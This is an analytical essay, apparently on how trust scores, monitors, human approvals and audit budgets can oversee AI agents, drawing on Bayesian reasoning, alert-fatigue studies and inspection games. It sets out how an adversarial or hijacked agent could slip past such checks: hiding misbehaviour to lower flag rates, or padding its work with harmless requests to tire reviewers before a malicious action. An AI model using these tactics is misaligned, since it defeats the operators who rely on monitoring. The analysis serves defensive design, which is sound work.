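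A penalty factor may, however, make up for something the model leaves out. The Beta rule, for example, can't represent a hijacking partway through a session. Weighting failures more heavily is a crude way to allow for that, and in such a model it isn't double counting. But the right size of the factor then depends on how often hijacks happen and how often the monitor flags a hijacked agent. A designer who can estimate those rates could put them into the model directly. Without estimates, there is little basis for choosing a factor of 10 over 3. The extra penalty therefore needs its own justification, and "trust should fall faster than it rises" doesn't provide one, because the score would fall faster than it rises even without the penalty.

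### When one mistake costs more than the other

The monitor can wrongly trust a compromised agent or wrongly restrict an honest one. If wrongly trusting does more harm, the monitor should restrict agents that are probably honest, and accept that it will often be mistaken. Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why pain, anxiety and vomiting are so often unnecessary. A false alarm from the body's defences does little harm, while a missed danger can be fatal.

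Suppose an unneeded approval request takes five minutes of an engineer's time, and wrongly letting the agent delete a database loses a little over eight hours, 99 times as much. The monitor should ask for approval whenever the expected loss from trusting the agent is higher than the expected loss from asking. If z is the ratio of the second loss to the first, that happens when the probability of compromise exceeds 1 / (1 + z), which here is 1 percent. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) derives a more general version of this formula that allows for inconsistent choices, and points out that even a modest difference between the two losses has a large effect. Raising z from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold from 50 to 10 percent, while raising it from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold only another 9 percentage points.

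A monitor can lower its trust faster than it raises it without believing anything false. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates this with a bet that offers a 1 percent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 percent chance of losing $1. A sensible person takes the bet while expecting to lose. In the paper's behavioural experiment, unequal costs changed what people chose, but a prompt meant to distort their beliefs had no detectable effect on their choices.

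This argument therefore supports a stricter threshold for action, not a higher estimate of the probability that the agent is compromised. An operator uses the same estimate for many decisions. After its first flag, the agent in the earlier example has a 2 percent probability of being compromised. That is enough to require approval for deleting a database, where the threshold is 1 percent, but far too low to stop the agent from reading a log file, where the threshold might be 50 percent. If the designer inflates the estimate to 60 percent out of caution, the agent loses permission to read the log file too. The operator also loses a way to check the monitor. If the estimates are honest, audits should find that about 2 in 100 of the sessions rated at 2 percent are compromised. Deliberately inflated estimates won't match the audits even when the monitor is working as designed, so the operator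 can't tell from a mismatch whether something is wrong.

The cost argument also gives no reason for slow recovery, because the threshold is the same on the way down as on the way up. The agent that needs approval at 2 percent falls below 1 percent again after four unflagged actions. On the cost argument alone, it should get its permission back then, about two minutes after losing it.

McKay and Efferson do allow for distorted beliefs when something prevents the decision-maker from forming accurate ones. An engineering equivalent would be a company that buys a monitoring product with a fixed threshold of 0.3 and can adjust only the penalty. Raising the penalty would then work, though not as well as moving the threshold.

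Too much distrust can also do more harm than too much trust. An agent patching a security hole during an attack may do more harm by waiting for approval than by making a mistake. Even minor false alarms add up over thousands of actions and can wear out the people who review them.

### Whether a steep fall deters

The incentive argument is that the threat of a lower trust score can deter an agent from misbehaving. It assumes that the agent wants to keep its authority, knows it will lose some if it misbehaves, and chooses its actions with this in mind. A large enough penalty then outweighs what the agent would gain by misbehaving. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that rational actors obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it.

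A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played people deciding whether to commit crimes. Crime rates rose sharply when the prompt said that offenders rarely get in trouble, fell as the stated punishment grew, and reached zero in all three scenarios when the prompt said that serious consequences were likely. This is evidence that a stated threat can change what a model does, at least when it is acting out a human role, but not that an unstated threat would. Many trust scores are hidden from the agent, which can at most infer from its lost permissions that its behavior is being tracked.

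Telling the agent the settings also has a drawback. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups increased because parents treated the fine as the price of being late. Similarly, an agent that knows the settings of Nomotic's rule can work out that five successes, or about three minutes of ordinary work, make up for a violation.

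Another experiment casts doubt on whether language models respond to penalties as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared human players with language models in a game where each player decides how many tokens to contribute and, in one version, can punish the others. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Punishment by fellow players is different from losing permissions, and more capable models may behave differently, but a designer can't assume that penalties will work.

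How much an agent values its authority depends on what kind of agent it is. An honest agent doesn't choose its mistakes, so the threat of losing authority can't deter them. A hijacked agent follows the planted instructions, which may need only one action. An adversarial agent has a reason to protect its authority, but only because it wants to use it. The threat can hold such an agent back until the opportunity it was waiting for arrives, and it weakens as the session runs out. At action 4,990 of 5,000, an agent whose trust falls to zero loses only ten actions.

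How strongly a penalty deters misbehaviour depends on its size and on how much misbehaving raises the chance of a flag. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and an agent that behaves well has a 1 percent chance of a flag per action. If misbehaving raises that chance to 20 percent, the agent expects to lose an extra 0.095 of its score per action. If it misbehaves carefully and the chance rises only to 2 percent, it expects to lose an extra 0.005. A steep penalty therefore gives an agent a reason to behave well, but also a reason to hide its misbehaviour, which may be easier.

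A steep fall in trust can still be useful when it deters nobody, because an agent that has lost write access can't delete the database, whatever its motives. But this benefit comes from containment, which the cost argument already covers. Deterrence looks like the weakest of the four arguments when an agent runs once and then stops. It would be stronger for agents whose records follow them from one job to the next, if they care about the next job.

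### How people lose trust

Slovic (1993) gives the best-known statement of the psychological argument in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, which deals with public distrust of the people who manage risks. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But in two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), the effect of news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry.

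Experiments with automation are closer to a monitor's situation with an agent, because people see a long series of successes and failures and report their trust after each one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a set of pictures and then gave them 40 memory tests. In each test, a participant chose which of two pictures had appeared before, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

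In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In cases that differed only in whether the aid was right, a failure moved trust about two and a half to three times as much as a success. This asymmetry is clear, but much smaller than the 14 to 1 ratio from Bayes' rule. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because participants didn't have to consider whether the aid was plotting against them.

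Guo and Yang fitted a Beta model with separate weights for success and failure to data from 39 people, who worked with four simulated drones over 100 trials. For most of them, the weight for failure was larger. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weights at 50 for a failure and 20 for a success. Trust then settles at 0.78 for a drone that is right 90 percent of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70 percent of the time, and more experience doesn't close the gap between trust and actual reliability.

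People also differ a good deal in how their trust changes. Guo and Yang's model tracked most participants' trust closely, but some participants' trust rose and fell unpredictably, and four reported almost no trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three types among 130 people. So a designer who wants a monitor to copy human trust would first have to choose which type to copy.

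People's reported trust may also differ from their behavior. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants worked with an AI system that made errors for a while and then stopped making them. Their performance with the system and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their reported trust did not. A monitor's score is meant to govern what the agent may do, so reliance, which recovered, is arguably a closer parallel to it than reported trust.

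More importantly, a fact about people doesn't settle how a monitor should behave. If people react strongly to bad acts because those acts are more informative, the psychology adds no support beyond the argument from evidence. Siegel and colleagues tested how people react when good and bad acts are equally informative about character. Their participants watched two people repeatedly decide whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. Participants held their opinion of the crueller person less firmly and revised it more readily, although an ideal Bayesian observer would have learned about both at the same rate. A monitor designed to make a bad reputation hard to lose would do nearly the opposite.

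If the asymmetry instead comes from a bias, a monitor has no reason to copy it. Participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues lost 5.0 points of trust when the aid's bad advice led them from a right answer to a wrong one, but only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and stayed right. The aid had made the same kind of error both times. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after a failed delivery, then rose to 65.6 after the robot put on a sad face and apologised, though it had made no further deliveries. A language model can produce an apology in a second, so an apology should not raise a monitor's trust.

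## False alarms and reviewers who stop looking

A flag lowers the trust score whether or not it is right, so the effect of a steep penalty depends on how many flags are false. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all flags are false, even if the monitor seems accurate.

### Why most flags are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The calculation uses Bayes' rule to find the share of flags that are real:

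share of flags that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)p)

Here b is the base rate, D is the share of hostile actions that the monitor flags, and p is the false alarm rate.

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is hostile, and the monitor flags 90 percent of hostile actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged actions, or about 0.9 percent, are hostile.

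Catching all 100 hostile actions would raise the share of real flags to only 1.0 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 8.3 percent. Axelsson therefore called the false alarm rate the limiting factor. His example was a site with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to keep false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that at 100 false alarms a day, nobody would bother to respond.

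Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate of hostile actions by agents, so the 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration. Hostile actions tend to cluster, because a hijacked agent may take many in one session. Several flags in the same session are therefore much stronger evidence than one, which is a good reason to keep a running score instead of reacting to each flag separately.

### What a long session does to an honest agent

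At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, only 0.7 percent of honest agents (0.99^500) get through 500 actions without a flag. The two-day agent takes that many actions in just under five hours. For 95 percent of honest agents to finish all 5,000 actions without a flag, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, which is also Axelsson's figure. These numbers assume that false alarms are independent. If they cluster, fewer agents get flagged, but those that do get more flags each.

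The effect on the trust score depends on the update rule. Under AgentCap's proportional rule, each false alarm counts as an anomaly, so an honest agent's score t settles where the average gain per action, (1 − p)r(1 − t), equals the average loss, pdt:

t = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + pd)

With AgentCap's defaults of r = 0.01 and d = 0.3, trust in an honest agent averages 0.77 when the false alarm rate is 1 percent and 0.39 when it is 5 percent.

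An agent is unlikely to reach the lower of these averages, because that many false alarms would almost certainly put it in the sandbox first. Even at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the agent spends slightly more than half its time below 0.8, the score it needs to send money under AgentCap's example bank policy. About one flag in 75 arrives when the score is already below 0.43, and a flag at that point puts the agent in the sandbox. The two-day agent gets about 50 flags, so even if it does nothing wrong, it has a considerable risk of losing all its permissions before it finishes.

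Dividing the formula by r(1 − p) shows that the average depends on the penalty and the recovery rate only through their ratio, d/r. For an honest agent to average 0.9, this ratio has to be (1 − p) / 9p. The table gives the ratio for four false alarm rates, along with the average score a compromised agent would get under each ratio if the monitor flagged 20 percent of its actions.

| False alarm rate | Honest agent's average at AgentCap's ratio of 30 | Ratio that keeps an honest agent at 0.9 | Compromised agent's average at that ratio |
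|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 111 | 0.03 |
| 0.4% | 0.89 | 28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 11 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 0.65 |

A designer should therefore measure the false alarm rate before choosing the ratio. AgentCap's ratio of 30 is about right for a monitor that flags 0.4 percent of harmless actions but much too harsh for one that flags 5 percent. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all flags are false, so the share of all actions flagged is an easy, rough estimate of the false alarm rate. In the example above, the monitor flags 1.009 percent of all actions, and its false alarm rate is 1 percent.

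The measurement has to come from the same kind of work the agent does, though. An agent that manages servers does more things that look dangerous than one that writes documentation, so using the same ratio for both would give the server agent a lower score for equally good conduct.

Tuning the ratio can't make up for a noisy monitor. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the ratio that is fair to honest agents also leaves trust in the compromised agent at 0.65, which would be high enough for most work in many systems.

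### What security analysts do with too many alarms

The best evidence on how people cope with constant false alarms comes from security operations centres, where analysts review alarms from an organisation's networks and computers. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

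The 99 percent in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. They found that most of the alarms counted in such estimates were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule matches what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

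Agents probably produce many benign triggers too. If a user asks an agent to delete a folder, a monitor that looks for deletions will flag the deletion even though the user requested it. A more precise rule for detecting deletions wouldn't help, because the monitor needs the user's request to distinguish authorized deletions from unauthorized ones.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of the alerts came from real attacks, and 49 percent were benign triggers. An analyst there would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find one real attack, so the example with 1 real flag in about 110 if anything understates the share of false alarms.

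Analysts adapt to false alarms by reading less. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review 119 publications and describe analysts who write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity, and rely too much on the severity ratings their tools assign. They define alert fatigue as any of three quantities exceeding what a centre can tolerate: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody examines, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift.

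The fall in accuracy matters most for a trust score, but it has the weakest support. Complaints about alert fatigue are well documented, but measured declines in performance are much less so. As evidence that accuracy falls, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. They also found few field studies of the proposed remedies.

Analysts can still judge alarms reasonably well when they take the time. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the right decision in 83 percent of cases but could seldom justify it correctly. The sample is small, and study participants are probably more attentive than analysts near the end of a shift.

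### How people approve agents' requests

People nearly always approve an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97 percent. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users object more often when they have something substantial to read, and they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

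Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

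The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people at work may well be more careful. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. The fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent is harder to dismiss because all the testers worked under the same conditions, though those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, reviewers missed 83 percent of dangerous commands while fresh, so they were not providing much protection even before the decline.

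Developers' accounts of their own habits support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The types included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote. It was 70 percent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who did not, so warning people about the risks may not help much.

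Reviewers can approve actions carelessly for reasons other than fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action individually. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and left ten for the participants to review. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. Of the excessive actions they were asked about, the first group approved 40 percent, the second 46 percent and the third 67 percent.

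The people who saw the most prompts were therefore the most careful. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The third group saw only the actions their rules hadn't already settled, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. Still, the result doesn't fit the expectation that people read each prompt more closely when they see fewer of them.

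Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

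Anthropic's data on experienced users suggested that some users who stop reading prompts supervise in other ways. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of the developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, but only 20 percent said they log or audit what agents do. A trust score needs a record of whether each action was acceptable, which watching alone doesn't provide.

### When careless approval counts as good conduct

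A careless approval can let a harmful action through. It does more damage if the system also treats the approval as evidence that the action was fine.

Suppose a false alarm lowers the two-day agent's score from 0.80 to 0.56, and the system starts asking an engineer to approve each action that changes anything. The score needs 79 normal actions to recover. In that time the engineer may get dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and after about 50 may be catching only one dangerous command in 20. If the agent has been hijacked in the meantime, the tired engineer will probably approve its harmful actions too. Under AgentCap's rule, any action that runs without the host system labelling it anomalous raises the score, so these harmful actions can help the agent regain its authority.

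By Bayes' rule, a tired reviewer's approval is very weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose reviewers approve 97 percent of harmless requests. If they are alert and refuse 90 percent of harmful ones, an approval lowers the log-odds that the agent is compromised by ln(0.97 / 0.10), or 2.27. If they are tired and refuse only 5 percent of harmful ones, it lowers the log-odds by ln(0.97 / 0.95), or 0.02. The tired reviewer's approval should count for less than a hundredth as much as the alert reviewer's, but a system that records only "approved" gives both the same credit.

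Claude Code's classifier sometimes makes a related mistake. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

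No experiment has followed the whole loop from a low score to careless approvals to an undeserved recovery. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the part where extra prompts wear the reviewer out. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C requests, then its reliability drops by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent. Turan tested this on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and varied how many went to the reviewer. With C at 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42 percent when it was sent only the riskiest 64 percent.

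Turan says that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. Reviewers in the model also perform better than those in Anthropic's data, where fresh reviewers missed most dangerous commands. The model is most useful for analysing attacks. If the system sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, an agent that pads its work with 50 harmless actions has a 40 percent chance of getting a malicious one approved afterwards. If the system sends only 26 percent, the agent needs around 100 harmless actions before its chances start to rise. A low trust score that triggers more prompts could therefore help an adversarial agent, which can generate harmless requests with almost no effort.

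Raising the score again may not restore the reviewer's attention either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Reviewers may work carelessly when trust is high because they feel safe, as well as when it is low because they are tired.

### Making flags fewer and more informative

A second automated check is the most direct remedy because it lowers the false alarm rate itself. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A second stage then reasoned more carefully about the flagged actions, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent. With AgentCap's settings, that reduction would raise an honest agent's average score from 0.26 to 0.89. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would also raise the share of flags that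 were real from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 50.

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage flags, so it can clear flags but cannot add any. With the second stage, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent, though this estimate is based on only 52 real cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after testing with the safety company Apollo Research.

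Grouping related flags also protects honest agents. An agent that tries three times to upload a file to the same unfamiliar server draws three flags about a single fact. Under AgentCap's defaults, those flags put a new agent in the sandbox, while one penalty for the group would leave its trust at 0.56. But grouping may hide a harmful action among harmless ones that look the same.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, suggest that the variety of rules set off is a better basis for grouping alerts than repetition. A harmless misconfiguration usually sets off the same rule repeatedly, while an attack with several steps is more likely to set off different ones. They combined this sign of risk with four others, including how rare an alert is and how severe its rule is, and tested the combination on eight sets of alerts from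 one company network and four test networks. They measured how well each method ranked real alerts above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combination scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

The score is the chance that a real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. If the results carried over to agents, and the two-day agent had one real flag among 50 false ones, ranking by severity would put about 14 false flags ahead of the real one. Ranking by the combination would put about four ahead, so the engineers would reach the real flag much sooner. But ranking doesn't improve the trust score unless low-ranked flags also carry smaller penalties.

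Severity should still help determine which actions people are asked to review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. But a monitor can also ask too rarely, and one that never acts on a signal is useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course, a waiting-time policy that a company follows instead of responding to each signal as it comes.

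Telling the monitor to ignore whatever keeps causing false alarms is the easiest remedy and the one that most needs a time limit. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a public library of rules for detecting attacks. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of those based on a file's path, 64 percent would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker gave the file the right name.

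Users of coding agents are also writing their own exclusions. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking them first, and that share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. The broadest rules don't apply in Claude Code's auto mode.

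An operator could measure how much attention the remaining approvals get. Anthropic's experiment suggests occasionally slipping in a dangerous-looking request that can't run and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. The system could then give approvals credit in proportion to the reviewer's recent catch rate, so an engineer who approves every planted request would add nothing to the agent's score.

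## Spending a limited number of audits

The audit budget is the number of audits an operator can carry out in a given period. For the two-day agent, it is 50 audits for 5,000 actions, or 1 percent. The operator has to choose which actions to audit. Tax offices and pollution inspectors face the same problem, and economists have developed much of the theory for it. AI researchers also study how to use a fixed review budget on models they do not trust.

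### When cheating stops paying

The simplest inspection game has one agent, one inspector and one action. If the agent cheats and nobody audits the action, it gains g. If an audit catches it, it loses the gain and also suffers a penalty L. Penalty here means what getting caught costs the agent, in the same units as the gain, and not the number of points its score falls. When the inspector audits with probability q, the agent can expect this from cheating:

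(1 − q)g − qL

The expression is zero when q = g / (g + L). Above that audit probability, an agent that cares only about its expected return does better by behaving.

Suppose an adversarial agent gains 10 units from copying a customer database and loses 90 if its authority is revoked. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the audit probability reaches 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent. The two-day agent's operator can audit only 1 percent of actions, so the penalty would have to be 990 units, or 99 times the gain. If an audit catches only half of the violations it examines, the operator has to audit 20 percent of actions for the 90-unit penalty to deter cheating.

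The formula also assumes that the operator keeps auditing when there seems to be nothing to find. Suppose an audit costs $50 and prevents $5,000 of harm if it catches a violation. An operator who decides each time whether to audit will do so only when the chance of a violation is above 1 percent. If agents behave better than that, the audits stop, and agents gain from cheating again. In equilibrium, agents cheat 1 percent of the time, and a heavier penalty reduces the number of audits but not the cheating. An operator can avoid this by setting a permanent audit rate in the software.

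### Letting past conduct decide who gets audited

A budget goes further if the chance of an audit depends on what earlier audits found. Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, showed that a tax office could in theory make evasion as rare as it likes on a fixed budget. The office sorts taxpayers into a small group with a moderate chance of an audit, a large group with a small chance, and a third group that it always audits. Cheats caught in the small group move to the large one. Anyone the office audits in the large group returns to the small group if honest and moves permanently to the third group if not.

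The office deliberately sets the audit rate in the small group low enough for cheating to pay, so a place there is a reward. Suppose it audits 10 percent of the small group and 0.5 percent of the large group each year. A taxpayer in the small group is 20 times as likely to leave it in a given year as a taxpayer in the large group is to leave that one, so only 1 taxpayer in 21 is in the small group and cheating at any time. The office audits fewer than 1 percent of all taxpayers each year. If it spread those audits evenly, and cheating paid at any audit rate below 20 percent, everyone would cheat.

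The weakness of this scheme is that it relies on patience. Someone who starts cheating in the large group would wait 200 years on average for an audit, and the threat of the third group works only on a person who cares about the distant future as much as the present. For the two-day agent, 200 rounds take about two hours, which is a more reasonable wait, but its session still ends.

Winston Harrington's 1988 model of pollution inspection uses only two groups. It addresses a puzzle described in *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999). Firms complied a significant part of the time, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

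Suppose clean operation costs a plant $10,000 a quarter and the law caps the fine at $20,000. A violator that pays the fine keeps the money it saved, so inspectors would have to visit half of all plants every quarter to make compliance worthwhile. Now suppose they inspect 5 percent of a trusted group each quarter and move any violators they find to a watched group without fining them. They inspect 20 percent of the watched group each quarter, fine the violators, and return the plants they find compliant to the trusted group.

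A watched plant that violates expects to pay $4,000 a quarter in fines, still far less than the $10,000 it costs to comply. But a watched plant that complies eventually returns to the trusted group, where it can violate for 20 quarters on average before an inspector catches it. If it complies only while watched, it pays for compliance in about 5 quarters out of every 25, or $2,000 a quarter on average. That is less than the $4,000 a quarter it would pay by violating and staying in the watched group indefinitely.

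Plants then comply 20 percent of the time, and the regulator inspects 8 percent of them each quarter. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would be $1,600 and no plant would comply. The result changes if a clean inspection only sometimes restores trust.

| Chance that a clean inspection restores trust | Average stay in the watched group | Average quarterly cost of complying while watched | Quarterly cost of never complying | Time in compliance | Plants inspected per quarter |
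|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 quarters | $2,000 | $4,000 | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 10 quarters | $3,333 | $4,000 | 33% | 10% |
| 25% | 20 quarters | $5,000 | $4,000 | 0% | 20% |

Slower recovery helps at first, because plants spend more time in the group where they comply. But once the average stay passes about 13 quarters, regaining trust is no longer worth the effort, so plants stop trying. All of them end up in the watched group, and they use two and a half times as many inspections as in the first row. A trust score that takes a whole session to recover could have the same effect on an agent that weighs its options.

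The turning point depends on a plant's compliance costs. At a 50 percent chance of return, a plant with costs of $15,000 would pay $5,000 a quarter to earn its way back, so it gives up, while its $10,000 neighbour keeps trying. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects more generally that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and their compliance costs being known. People may also respond less abruptly than the table suggests. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), laboratory participants moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman doubt that movement between groups is needed to explain the puzzle. In their account, the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange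 for more compliance in others.

A bigger problem with copying Harrington's scheme for AI agents is that every trusted plant in the example violates the rules, and plants want to earn trust because it gives them the freedom to do so. That may be tolerable when the aim is to reduce total pollution. But a trusted agent has the most authority and can do the most harm, so the operator would be securing good behaviour from the agents that can do the least harm. Agents would need some other reason to earn trust, such as being able to finish the job without waiting for approvals, which would only motivate an agent that wants to finish the job.

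### Escalating fines for air pollution

US air pollution law provides the best field evidence on enforcement that depends on past conduct. The EPA classes plants as compliant, regular violators or high priority violators, and inspections and fines rise steeply from one class to the next. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damages would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519 percent higher to keep damages the same.

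One example is a large oil refinery in Texas that had only minor violations until 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other compounds. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012, it was fined twice as much for a minor release as it had been for similar releases before. The extra scrutiny lasted until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and the refinery was back at the ordinary level of scrutiny in 2013.

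The study covers nearly all plants in the most polluting industries over seven years, with more than 2.3 million observations, each of one plant in one quarter. Blundell and colleagues used the timing of plants' investments to infer how much plants dislike fines, inspections and high priority status, then simulated how the same plants would act under other rules. In the 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that the status alone costs a plant the equivalent of a $10,900 fine per quarter, perhaps because it damages the plant's reputation. If all violators faced equal fines, nearly 23 times as many plants would have high priority status, and regulators would have to make 120 percent more inspections.

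These figures come from a model of how plants would respond, since no regulator abolished the escalation. They are still decent evidence that past conduct should affect how an inspector treats someone. They don't support making the escalation ever steeper, because in the same simulations a faster rise in fines for high priority violators had only a small effect on pollution. The refinery also regained its standing by fixing equipment, not by staying out of trouble for a while, and a count of unflagged actions doesn't measure repairs.

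### Dividing audits between kinds of action

An operator also has to decide which of a single agent's actions to audit. In models called audit games, a defender commits to a set of audit rates, and an attacker who knows them picks the most rewarding violation. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) added a second choice for the defender, how severely to punish violations. They had in mind hospitals and banks that guard personal records. Harsher punishment also hurts the defender in these models, so the maximum isn't automatically the best choice.

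In practice, a monitor should spread its audits so that no kind of violation is more tempting than another. Suppose the two-day agent takes 40 irreversible actions, each worth 10 units to an attacker, and makes 400 changes to live code, each worth 1 unit. Its other actions are worth nothing to an attacker, and the penalty is 10 units. The inspection formula requires audits of half the irreversible actions and an eleventh of the code changes, or about 56 audits in total. With only 50, the best split is about 20 audits of irreversible actions and 30 of code changes, which leaves an attacker an expected gain of about 0.17 units from a violation of either kind. Raising the penalty from 10 to 12 would lower the requirement to 49 audits, so 50 would be enough to remove the temptation.

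A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), lets the punishment vary by type of violation and includes auditors who can check only some types. Its model suits a company whose security engineers can judge network commands but not payments. The theory is less developed for auditors who make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for a related problem but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work.

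### A minimum rate of random audits

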